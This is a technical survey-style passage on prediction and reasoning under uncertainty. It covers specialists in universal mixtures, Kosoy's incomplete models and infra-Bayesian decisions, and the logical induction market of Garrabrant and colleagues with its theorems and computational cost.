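Specialists can help even a mixture over all computable predictors, which already contains countless combinations of simpler rules. The bits outside a specialist's pattern may not follow any computable rule, and then no hypothesis in the mixture describes the whole sequence. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) studies sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it. It proves that for some of these sequences the universal mixture's forecasts of the even bits do not converge to certainty. The construction uses the mixture's own forecasts to choose the odd bits.

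The failure is connected with the probability that is lost when defective predictors never produce an answer. Rescaling the mixture's two next-bit probabilities to add up to 1 makes its forecasts converge on every computable pattern of this kind.

Convergence can be very slow, though. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove that even the rescaled mixture's errors on the repeated bits, meaning the probabilities it gives to the wrong bits, can add up to infinity. If each error is raised to any fixed power above 1, the sum is always finite, but the best known bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern. They obtain a polynomial bound instead when the task is to learn a rule that labels arbitrary inputs and runs within a fixed time limit. Such a rule might distinguish black-and-white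 films from colour ones, which is much simpler than predicting the films themselves.

If the errors have an infinite total, long-range predictions can fail even when each forecast is closer to certainty than the last. With errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of getting N bits right in a row would be 1/(N + 1), which approaches zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply this to the old question of whether the sun will always rise. After a long run of zeros, the mixture gives a probability close to 1 that all later bits will be 0. When only the even bits are always 0, its probability for the next even bit can get close to 1 while the product of its forecasts for all later even bits is zero. The odd bits that cause this are uncomputable, and every computable probability law gives the set of such sequences a probability of zero. With the specialist in the earlier example, the product of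 the forecasts for the even bits is at least 1/3, whatever the odd bits are.

The universal mixture would have the same protection if it contained a hypothesis that followed the pattern where it applied and copied the mixture's own forecasts elsewhere. The ordinary mixture contains no such hypothesis because its forecasts are too hard for its hypotheses to compute. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) instead uses a mixture over programs that can consult a reflective oracle, as in the work on the grain-of-truth problem. This mixture does contain such a hypothesis, so its total log loss on the patterned bits is at most (K + C) ln 2 nats, where K is the length in bits of the program for the pattern and C is a constant. This bound grows only linearly with K. However, no program can compute a reflective oracle.

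### What silence cannot express

Some partial knowledge applies in every round but does not determine every outcome's probability. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of a sequence of symbols from 0 to 3 in which the next symbol is always odd. An expert with only this information shouldn't abstain, because it can rule out 0 and 2. But it can't give a complete forecast either, because the information doesn't determine how to divide the probability between 1 and 3. In another example, there are three symbols, and the only information is that each has a probability of at least 0.1 in every round. This holds for any process observed through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random symbol 30% of the time.

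An incomplete model represents partial knowledge as the set of all probability distributions that satisfy the stated constraints. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A complete expert corresponds to a set with one member, and a specialist to a set that fixes the probabilities in some rounds and allows any probabilities in the others.

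Kosoy combines incomplete models through a betting market, adapting a method that Garrabrant and colleagues developed for logical uncertainty. The market prices form a probability distribution over the whole future sequence, and each trader can buy any bet at its expected value under those prices. Each incomplete model has traders who profit if the true distribution belongs to its set. In the three-symbol example, suppose the market probability of symbol 2 is 0.04. A ticket that pays $1 if symbol 2 comes next then costs 4 cents, but it is worth at least 10 cents under every distribution in the set, so a trader buys it. When all three prices are at least 10 cents, they satisfy the constraint and the trader does nothing.

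A theorem about separating convex sets guarantees that such a bet exists for any convex set and any price distribution at a positive distance from it. Kosoy's traders ignore deviations smaller than a chosen tolerance and increase their bets gradually beyond it, so that their orders vary continuously with the price.

The market then needs prices at which the traders jointly gain nothing, whatever happens. For a single bit, consider how many tickets on 1 the traders want in total at each price:

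- If they still want to buy at $1, the price is $1, and nobody can profit from paying $1 for a ticket that pays at most $1.
- If they want to sell even at a price of zero, the price is zero, and the sellers receive nothing for tickets that may have to pay out.
- Otherwise, total demand is positive at zero and negative at $1. Since it varies continuously, it must be zero at some price in between, and there the traders' gains and losses cancel.

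A fixed-point theorem extends this argument to distributions over infinite sequences. The resulting prices give positive probability only to sequences on which the traders' combined bet pays the most. Because the traders pay the bet's expected value under these prices, they can't make a profit.

Kosoy also gives each trader a limited budget and scales the traders' bets so that their total possible loss is finite. Any trader's profit comes out of the others' losses, so no trader can profit without limit. But if the true distribution belongs to a trader's set, each of its bets has an expected gain of at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. With probability 1, a trader that kept making such bets would profit without limit. The bets must therefore shrink toward zero, which can happen only if the prices approach the set to within the trader's tolerance. Kosoy's theorem follows from using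 traders with smaller and smaller tolerances. It states that for any countable list of incomplete models that meet some technical conditions, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that contains the true distribution.

The theorem assumes less than guarantees for the realizable case but more than regret bounds that hold for any data. The data only have to satisfy one of the listed constraints, and an adversary who sees the forecasts may choose everything else. Several incomplete models can be true at once, and the forecasts converge to all of them. In a mixture, by contrast, complete experts share a fixed total weight, so one gains weight only when others lose it.

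### What the theorem gives up

The forecasts converge to the set but may stay far from the true probabilities within it. Even convergence to the set is weaker than the merging that Blackwell and Dubins proved for Bayesian mixtures, which covers all future events, however distant. Kosoy uses a distance between distributions that gives less weight to events further in the future. For the repeated-bit pattern, the forecast probability that the pattern will hold k pairs from now approaches 1 for each fixed k, but the theorem does not imply that the forecast probability of the pattern holding forever approaches 1.

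The theorem also gives no rate, so it doesn't show how many observations the forecaster needs. Later work gives rates in narrower settings. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes a market for a finite list of incomplete models, with one trader for each. In each round, the error relative to a model is the squared Hellinger distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution in the model. This distance is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the two distributions' probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error relative to a true model is at most ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models. This is close to the corresponding bound for a Bayesian mixture.

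Suppose an incomplete model says the next bit is 0 with probability at least 0.9, and the market's forecast for 0 is 0.6. The nearest permitted distribution gives 0 a probability of 0.9, and its squared distance D from the forecast is 0.065. The trader's wealth is multiplied by √(0.9/0.6) + D = 1.29 if the bit is 0 and by √(0.1/0.4) + D = 0.57 if it is 1. At the market's own probabilities, the average of these factors is 1, so the bet is fair. If the true probability is 0.9, the average is 1.22. If the forecast already satisfies the constraint, both factors equal 1, and the trader keeps its money just as a silent specialist does. With 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, the total error is at most 12.2, so a deviation as large as this one can happen at most 187 times.

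Kusum obtains a rate for incomplete models that limit the probability of the next bit to a computable interval. The comparison hypothesis again copies the mixture, but moves any forecast outside the interval to the nearest endpoint. The expected sum of the squared distances from the mixture's forecasts to the intervals is at most half of (K + C) ln 2, where K is now the length of a program that computes the intervals. If K + C is 100 bits, the expected number of rounds in which the mixture's forecast misses the interval by more than 0.1 is at most 3,466.

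A different approach allows incomplete predictions. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), a learner may name several possible labels. Its answer is correct if one of them is right and the true hypothesis permits all of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible limit on mistakes in N rounds is constant, proportional to √N, or equal to N, depending on the set of hypotheses.

### From incomplete models to decisions

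An incomplete model does not determine an action's expected reward, because different distributions in the set imply different expected rewards. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and collaborators introduced in 2020, an agent chooses the action whose lowest expected reward is highest. Suppose that two slot machines pay the same prize, the first with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent chooses the second machine, because its lowest possible probability of paying out is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first.

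If a reasoner learns by simply applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set, it may abandon a plan that was best at the start, because the worst distribution for the rest of the plan need not be the worst for the whole plan. The infra-Bayesian update therefore stores, with each distribution, the expected reward from the possibilities that the observation has ruled out. The reasoner can then still judge the whole plan by its minimum expected reward, so it has no reason to change the plan.

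*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices. In one experiment, the agent chose between two machines that gave a reward with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, the better machine sometimes lost the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents did. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the action they rated highest.

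| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but only as well as one with the right prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's because of its caution. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

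Theoretical work aims for slower growth, but measures regret differently. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, treats each round as a game in which the learner picks an action and an adversary picks a distribution from the set that the true model allows for that action. Regret is how far the learner's reward falls short of what someone who knew the true model could guarantee. This standard is easier to meet than that of the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy note that the hindsight standard can make regret grow exponentially with episode length in some problems of this type. Kosoy's standard does not always reward pessimism, because if several models on the list are true, a learner with low regret against all of them must do about as well as the most favourable one guarantees.

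Appel and Kosoy use their market of incomplete models to make such decisions. A forecast can satisfy a true model and still be too optimistic, for example if it predicts a reward of 0.9 when the model guarantees at least 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8. They therefore add a trader that profits whenever the forecasts overstate the reward. For two classes of problems, the resulting algorithm's regret grows roughly as √T over T rounds, but the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

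Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a class of problems that a learner can handle in polynomial time with regret of about √T over T rounds. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is a linear function of both, and each incomplete model is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The learner does not have to fully identify the true equations, because it can ignore possibilities that the adversary never uses. Several small generalizations of this class are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for any of them would also provide efficient algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known ones.

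## Logical induction: traders who respond to the price

The market that Kosoy adapted comes from Garrabrant and colleagues, who designed it for uncertainty about unfinished computations and proofs. Their traders can base their orders on current prices. A trader can therefore make money by exploiting an inconsistency between two prices, even without any information about what the sentences being priced mean.

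Suppose a share that pays $1 if a sentence φ is true costs 30 cents, and a share that pays $1 if φ is false costs 40 cents. A trader with no opinion about φ can buy both for a sure profit of 30 cents, which is a Dutch book. To prevent traders from repeatedly profiting this way, the two prices must add up to about $1. A complete expert in a Bayesian mixture could not contribute this constraint on the prices without also giving a probability for φ.

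### Sentences as bets

Each day, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language and must buy or sell shares in it at that price. Meanwhile, a deductive process slowly proves theorems and adds them to a list. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to price sentences accurately long before the deductive process proves them.

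Some proofs take a very long time to arrive, and some sentences have no proof or disproof at all, so traders can't simply wait for their shares to pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's cash and shares in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false in a way that respects the words "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the list so far true. Such a world can be mathematically impossible. Early on, some plausible worlds make both "this digit of π is 7" and "this digit of π is 8" true, because ruling out the combination takes a theorem of arithmetic that isn't on the list yet.

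A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on the list on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 and then gains 50 cents a day without risk.

A trader can also profit from sentences that never pay out. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of another sentence ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If "φ or ψ" later appears on the list, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever proved.

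Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits them. A trader is polynomial-time if its computing time on day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion.

The criterion is weaker than the Dutch book requirement in two ways. It allows profits that would take too much computation to find, and it allows any finite profit, such as the 90 cents a bookmaker could win by knowing a digit of π. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) restates the main existence theorem: for any deductive process, some program computes prices that satisfy the criterion.

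### Building the prices

The traders' orders and today's prices depend on each other, so each trader submits a formula that gives the number of shares it would buy or sell at every possible set of prices. The algorithm then processes these formulas in three stages, which Garrabrant and colleagues call Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

Budgeter limits each trader's losses to a budget of b dollars. Suppose that in some plausible world a trader has only $3 left and today's order would lose $6. Budgeter halves the order, or cuts it further if another plausible world requires it. If the trader's original orders have already lost b dollars in some plausible world, Budgeter permanently stops it from trading. A trader whose losses never reach b is unaffected. Any trader that exploits the prices has limited losses, so it can still exploit them under a large enough budget.

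TradingFirm combines all polynomial-time traders into one. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit and runs each program up to its limit. A program that doesn't produce a valid order in time makes no trade. TradingFirm then takes a weighted sum of the orders, in which the kth trader with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b), for every positive whole number b. On day n it includes only the first n traders, and it can compute the sum over all budgets in finite time because large enough budgets don't restrict any of them. The weights add up to 1. Since a trader with a budget of b dollars can lose at most b dollars, the firm can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2.

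MarketMaker looks for prices at which the firm's combined order for day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm can therefore gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, so its total gain stays below $1.

These limits rule out exploitation. Suppose the third trader on the list never loses as much as $4. The firm includes a copy of this trader with a budget of $4 and a weight of 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. The rest of the firm cannot lose more than $2, and the firm as a whole never gains as much as $1, so the copy's weighted gains must stay below $3. The trader's own gains after it joins the firm must therefore stay below 128 × $3 = $384. Similar accounting gave the regret bound for a market of Kelly bettors.

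### Finding the price

There are always prices at which the firm cannot profit. For a single sentence, this follows from the argument about demand at different prices that Kosoy also uses. For many sentences at once, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous function from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point fixed. The theorem holds in any number of dimensions, and a list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube.

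Garrabrant and colleagues apply the theorem to a function that adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. The function then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but it works because the function leaves a price unchanged only if the firm does not trade that sentence, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0. At a fixed point, the firm therefore makes no profit in any world, as in the case of a single sentence.

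The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not provide a way to find it. Suppose the only trader orders 1 − a − b shares each of φ and "not φ", where a and b are their prices. At prices of 0.30 and 0.40, it orders 0.30 shares of each, so the function raises the prices to 0.60 and 0.70. These add up to 1.30, so the trader sells 0.30 shares of each, and the function moves the prices back to 0.30 and 0.40. Repeating the adjustment would alternate between these two pairs of prices forever, although any two prices that add up to 1, such as 0.45 and 0.55, are a fixed point. MarketMaker instead tries every finite list of rational prices in turn until one passes its test. Some list always passes because the test allows the trader a small gain, and rational prices close enough to a fixed point keep the gain within that limit.

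### "My price today is below 0.5"

Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous functions, so the algorithm needs traders whose orders don't jump when a price changes slightly. A program computes the prices, so arithmetic can express statements about them, including a sentence that means "my price today is below 0.5". A share in this sentence is worth $1 if its price is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise. If a trader bought one share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at any other price, it would trade at every price, so no price could balance its orders.

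Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only formulas built from prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and a form of division that can't divide by numbers near zero, all of which are continuous. A permitted trader could buy one share at 0.49 or less, sell one share at 0.51 or more, and change its order steadily in between, making no trade at 0.50. In effect, traders can see prices only to limited precision.

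At a price of exactly 0.50, the sentence is false and the share is overpriced by 50 cents. But a continuous trader that sold at 0.50 would also have to sell at prices slightly below it, where the sentence is true and selling loses money.

The same reasoning works for other thresholds. If the sentence for day n states that its own price on day n is below 0.8, that price approaches 0.8 as n grows. It is sometimes slightly below 0.8 and sometimes slightly above, and the proportion of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, the person will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Being confident that the claim is true, or that it is false, would make the person wrong, so the only stable belief is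 very close to 80%.

A logical inductor also learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own current prices. For example, a sentence for each day n might state that the price of some other sentence on that day is between 0.6 and 0.7. The probability assigned to this statement approaches 1 on days when the price is clearly inside the range, and 0 on days when the price is clearly outside it. The margin that counts as "clearly" can shrink towards zero over time.

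### What the prices learn

Most theorems about logical inductors have similar proofs. If the prices repeatedly had some defect that a fast program could detect, a trader could profit from it without limit, which the criterion forbids. The table gives simplified versions of the traders, whose orders change abruptly at certain prices. The full proofs make the orders continuous and limit how many shares a trader holds at a time.

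| Property of the prices | Trader that would profit otherwise |
|---|---|
| Each sentence's price converges | Buys a share when it is cheap, sells it when it is expensive, and repeats |
| If exactly one of several sentences is true, their prices approach a sum of 1 | Buys one share of each when the sum is too low, and sells one of each when it is too high |
| Theorems that a fast program can list get prices near 1 | Buys a share below 1 − ε, waits for the proof, then buys a share of a later theorem |
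| Unpredictable sentences that are true with frequency p get prices near p | Buys shares below p − ε, of which a fraction p pay out |
| A sentence with no disproof keeps a positive price in the limit | Buys one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, and so on, for at most $1 in total |

The first two properties help establish coherence in the limit. The limiting prices give every theorem a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0, and obey the other laws of probability. By the result of Mercier and colleagues, no program can compute these limits. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 was already coherent in the limit. Even a reasoner that gives each sentence a price of 0 until its proof appears will eventually give every theorem a price of 1. The advantage of logical inductors is how well they price sentences before the proofs appear.

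#### Predicting theorems before their proofs

The third property in the table is provability induction. If a polynomial-time program can write down a theorem φₙ for each n, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, no matter how long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n would prove the claim for that input, but this may take far longer than n days. The price on day n of the claim for input n still approaches 1.

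Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without rigorous proofs, and G. H. Hardy. After checking enough of Ramanujan's results, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it. The theorem doesn't give the number of results Hardy would have to check first.

Pricing the nth sentence on day n is an arbitrary choice. If a fast program can list the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, another fast program can list only φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on, so the price of the sentence numbered n² on day n must also approach 1.

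#### Learning frequencies

When a sequence of sentences has no usable pattern, the prices approach the frequency of true sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence pseudorandom with frequency p if the frequency of true sentences is p in every infinite selection that a polynomial-time program can describe, even when the selection depends on the market prices.

On day n, a polynomial-time trader has time to compute the nth digit of π, so the prices for that digit must approach the truth. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use as their example the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value for n = 4 has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. If no fast program can predict these digits, the price on day n of "the nth of these digits is a 7" approaches 0.1 as n grows. The price of each sentence still converges to 0 or 1 over time.

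A reasoner can give sensible probabilities and still look badly calibrated for a long time. Suppose the first sentence is about whether one of these digits is even, the next ten are all about a second digit, the next hundred about a third, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should say 0.5 every time. But if the digit behind a block of a billion sentences is even, then by the end of that block nearly all the sentences priced at 0.5 have been true.

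Under the calibration theorem, if infinitely many sentences get a price near 0.8, the proportion of them that are true either settles near 0.8 or keeps returning there. A stronger theorem applies when a fast program can check each sentence before the reasoner has to price the next one. In that case, the average difference between price and truth value converges to zero.

#### Respecting relations between sentences

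The prices also come to satisfy relations between sentences before anyone has worked out which sentences are true. Suppose a fast program can list groups of seven sentences, with exactly three true sentences in each group. As n grows, the total price of the nth group on day n approaches 3, even if finding out which three are true takes far longer. Individual prices may rise or fall as new theorems appear, but the total stays close to 3. The same holds for any linear inequality between truth values that a fast program can write down. For instance, if one sentence implies another, the price of the first should not be higher than the price of the second.

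### Sentences that no proof settles

The last property in the table, non-dogmatism, applies to sentences that have neither a proof nor a disproof, such as "Peano arithmetic is consistent" (assuming it is). The limiting price of such a sentence is strictly between 0 and 1. It is also at least C × 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence and C is a constant, so simpler sentences have a higher minimum price.

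For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's price on day n for "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n increases. The price of the claim that there is no such proof of any length does not approach 1, because the axioms cannot exclude worlds with extra "nonstandard" numbers, larger than every ordinary number. In some of these worlds, such a number encodes a proof of a contradiction.

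In the raven example, a Bayesian mixture that includes the true process becomes certain that all ravens are black. The logician Haim Gaifman asked for similar behaviour in mathematics, where confidence in a universal claim would approach 1 as the reasoner checked more and more cases. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method that is coherent in the limit can always do this.

#### Beyond the universal mixture

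Non-dogmatism extends to infinite sets of axioms. If a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with the deductive process's underlying theory, the limiting prices assign a positive probability to all of them being true together.

A logical inductor can also predict observations. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols to the language that no axiom mentions and let each stand for one bit of data. The limiting prices then dominate the universal mixture, so their total log loss never exceeds the mixture's by more than a constant. The domination is strict, because for any number of nats, there are strings on which the mixture's loss exceeds that of the limiting prices by more than that number. However, no program can compute either the limiting prices or the mixture, and the theorem does not show how good the prices are on any particular day.

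The universal mixture is weak at arithmetic. To use it as a logical reasoner, we could number the sentences of arithmetic, treat their truth values as a sequence of bits, and condition the mixture on one more axiom of Peano arithmetic each day. But the probability that the mixture gives to the first n axioms approaches zero as n grows. Each conditional probability is a ratio with this shrinking number in the denominator, and nothing ensures that the ratio remains sensible.

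The probability has to approach zero because the mixture is approximable from below. A program with access to coin tosses could use the approximations to generate sequences with the mixture's own probabilities. If the probability of all the axioms together were positive, the program would have some chance of generating a consistent set of answers to every question of arithmetic, which is impossible even with coin tosses. The limiting prices avoid this problem because a program can only approach them through estimates that may move down as well as up, so they are not approximable from below.

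Conditioning works for logical inductors. If we divide the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ, and cap the result at 1, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original theory plus ψ. The cap is necessary because early prices may be badly inconsistent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents while ψ costs 1 cent, the uncapped conditional probability is 1,200%. The reasoner can also add one axiom a day, so it can start from pure logic and end up with Peano arithmetic.

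The theorem does not guarantee reasonable answers when conditioning on a mathematical falsehood. In 1993, before the proof of Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could sensibly say that if it were false, some elliptic curve would not be modular. Once a theorem has a proof, anything follows from its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues expect reasonable answers while the proof is still far off, but they have no guarantee.

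### Predicting the world or correcting the aggregate

In methods modelled on the universal mixture, each expert predicts the data, and the aggregate gives more weight to the accurate ones. In logical induction, only the aggregate has to predict. Each trader looks at the combined prices and tries to profit from a mistake in them. Garrabrant and colleagues summarize this difference as keeping the experts small and list it among the likely reasons for the method's success.

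One example trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", buys the cheaper and sells the more expensive. This trader contributes a single rule of logic. Others might use the fact that two programs always give the same output, or that one type of sentence is usually overpriced. No trader has to account for how its rule fits with the others, because the search for a balancing price combines them. A specialist can also contribute narrow knowledge, but only by giving a probability. An incomplete model is closer to these traders, since it can require two probabilities to add up to 1 without fixing either.

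The algorithm doesn't interpret the sentences either. It receives only a series of statements from the deductive process, such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true". The prices come to reflect arithmetic if the statements come from a prover for arithmetic, or set theory if they come from a prover for set theory. Some of the sentences could also describe pixels in a webcam image, so that one market would handle both empirical and logical uncertainty.

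### A criterion about the long run

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Someone could therefore take a logical inductor and set every price to zero on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", and it would still be a logical inductor. A trader could make a large profit that day, but it would be finite, and the criterion forbids only unlimited gains.

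Regret bounds are stricter in this respect because they hold after every round, and under log loss a single price of zero for a true statement can violate them. We cannot tell from the logical induction criterion alone whether a logical inductor's prices today are sensible.

The algorithm described above guarantees more than the criterion requires, because its limits on traders' gains, such as $384 for the third trader with a budget of $4, apply at every stage. But the limit doubles with each step down the list. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, it is 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars, or more than $10³⁰.

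### Every logical inductor is a market

The criterion refers only to prices, so a program might satisfy it without simulating any traders. Even so, every logical inductor's prices are the prices of some market.

To see why, suppose every polynomial-time trader, with every whole-dollar budget, trades at the prices of any given logical inductor. Each of these budgeted traders has a finite limit G on its gains. If its losses never reach its budget, its gains are limited because it cannot exploit the prices. If its losses do reach the budget, Budgeter stops it after a finite number of trades, which can bring only a finite gain.

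Suppose we multiply the orders of the kth trader with budget b by 2^(−k−b)/(1 + G), so that all the traders together can gain at most $1. If we then add one more trader who takes the other side of every order, purchases and sales balance every day at the inductor's prices, and the added trader never loses more than $1.

A trader who accepts every order could balance the market at any prices, so the important part of the result is the limit on this trader's losses. If some polynomial-time trader could exploit the prices, the trader who accepts every order would lose money without limit, however small the exploiting trader's weight. Logical inductors are therefore exactly the computable prices at which someone with limited money could trade against all polynomial-time traders forever, provided the traders' weights are positive and suitably chosen. The argument does not provide a way to compute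 the weights, because it does not include a method for finding G. It also does not imply that a program that produces such prices contains anything resembling traders.

### Other versions of the market

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the same algorithm works with traders that run in linear time instead of polynomial time, although the resulting prices would reflect fewer patterns. They also suggest hiding the prices from traders and letting them sample truth values for sentences according to the market's probabilities.

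Another version replaces the search for balancing prices with a reflective oracle, restricted to questions about programs that finish within a time limit. A trade is now a probability distribution over strings of truth values. The trader pays $1 and receives T(x)/P(x) dollars if the true string is x, where T(x) is the trader's probability for x and P(x) is the market's. This ratio is the factor p/m by which a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied. Suppose the market gives a sentence a probability of 0.25, and a trader conditions the market's distribution on that sentence being true. The trader receives $4 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, as if it had bought four shares at 25 cents. A trader that copies the market's distribution unchanged always gets its dollar back, like a silent specialist.

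The market's distribution is a mixture of the traders' distributions, weighted toward shorter programs. Any trader that may have exceeded its budget counts as a copy of the market. The market program therefore has to use its own output, which the oracle makes possible without an endless regress. The result looks much like the universal mixture, with traders in place of hypotheses.

However, a trader's distribution does not necessarily match its beliefs. If a trader believes a sentence has a probability of 0.8 and the market price is 0.5, it expects to receive $1.36 by reporting 0.8 and $1.60 by putting its whole dollar on the sentence. This version also limits each trader's daily loss to $1. Most of the traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs can work within this limit, but the claim that all the theorems carry over was only a conjecture in the original proposal.

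More recent proposals use logical induction to study agents. One is to define an action as something that happens because the reasoner believes it will. A reasoner with accurate beliefs about its own prices could learn to recognize such actions. Another is that the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders could model a reasoner's initial biases. Every order produces a logical inductor, but traders near the top of the list have far more influence at first. The algorithm must eventually run every trader and can't save computation by leaving out those at the bottom, because a trader with a tiny weight can still make unlimited profits if the market ignores it.

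## What each method costs to compute

Most of the computation in a Bayesian mixture goes into running the experts. Once N experts have produced their probabilities, the mixture needs N multiplications to compute its forecast and about N more to update the weights. Hedge needs about the same. Running a million experts that each take a millisecond would take one processor about 17 minutes per forecast, while combining their answers would take a few milliseconds. Running time grows in proportion to N, while the limit on regret grows only with the logarithm of N, so a reasoner that adds experts usually runs out of computing power long before the additions raise its regret much.

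A market of Kelly bettors takes no more computation than a Bayesian mixture, because its price can be calculated directly as the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' beliefs. The traders in logical induction may respond to prices in almost any continuous way, so no formula gives the balancing price and the algorithm has to search for it.

No program can compute the universal mixture, and Kusum points out that a more powerful computer would not help. Suppose the mixture could consult an oracle that answers questions no program can settle, such as whether a given program ever halts. If its hypotheses may consult the same oracle, no program with that oracle can compute the mixture over this larger class. Reflective oracles avoid this regress, but a program can at best approach one in the limit.

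### Searching for prices

With a single price, a binary search quickly finds a price that balances the market. If traders want to buy at a price of 0 and sell at a price of 1, the search tries 0.5. If traders still want to buy, a balancing price lies above 0.5, and if they want to sell, one lies below. Each trial halves the interval, so 14 trials locate a balancing price to within 0.0001. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) uses the same search in a method that chooses each forecast so that an imagined opponent looking for errors in the record cannot gain. Even with approximate answers, the method's guaranteed average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds.

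Binary search fails with several prices because changing one price can alter the orders for every sentence, so a single trial no longer rules out half the possibilities. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* proves that a suitable forecast always exists in many dimensions too, but gives no way to compute it.

In logical induction, MarketMaker searches for prices by brute force, testing each list of prices against every combination of truth values for the sentences in the day's orders. For ten sentences, prices spaced 0.0001 apart form about 10⁴⁰ lists, each with up to 1,024 combinations to check. Budgeter adds more computation because it must determine which combinations are still plausible.

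More sophisticated general methods do not improve much on this. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) considers algorithms that can only evaluate a function at chosen points. Suppose the function maps lists of n numbers between 0 and 1 to lists of the same kind, and its outputs change at most L times as fast as its inputs. The best known method needs on the order of (L/ε)ⁿ⁻¹ evaluations to find a point that the function moves by no more than ε, which is close to the least possible. With ten prices, L = 10 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives 10³⁶.

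An algorithm that can read the function's program might do better, but there is evidence against a fast general method. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a combinatorial principle guarantees that a solution exists (Goldberg 2011, *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*). The class includes finding a Nash equilibrium and some problems of finding market equilibria. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for the whole class. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) proves that finding approximate fixed points is PPAD-hard as the number of dimensions grows, even when the required accuracy is fixed and rough and the function's output changes at a limited rate.

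High accuracy can make the problem hard even in two dimensions. In a combinatorial version, each point of a fine triangular grid has one of three colours, and the colouring rules guarantee that some small triangle has a corner of each colour. Finding such a triangle is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is both PPAD-hard and in PPAD. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) builds on this result to prove hardness for forecasts that influence what they forecast. A logical inductor faces both difficulties, since it prices more and more sentences while its tolerance halves every day.

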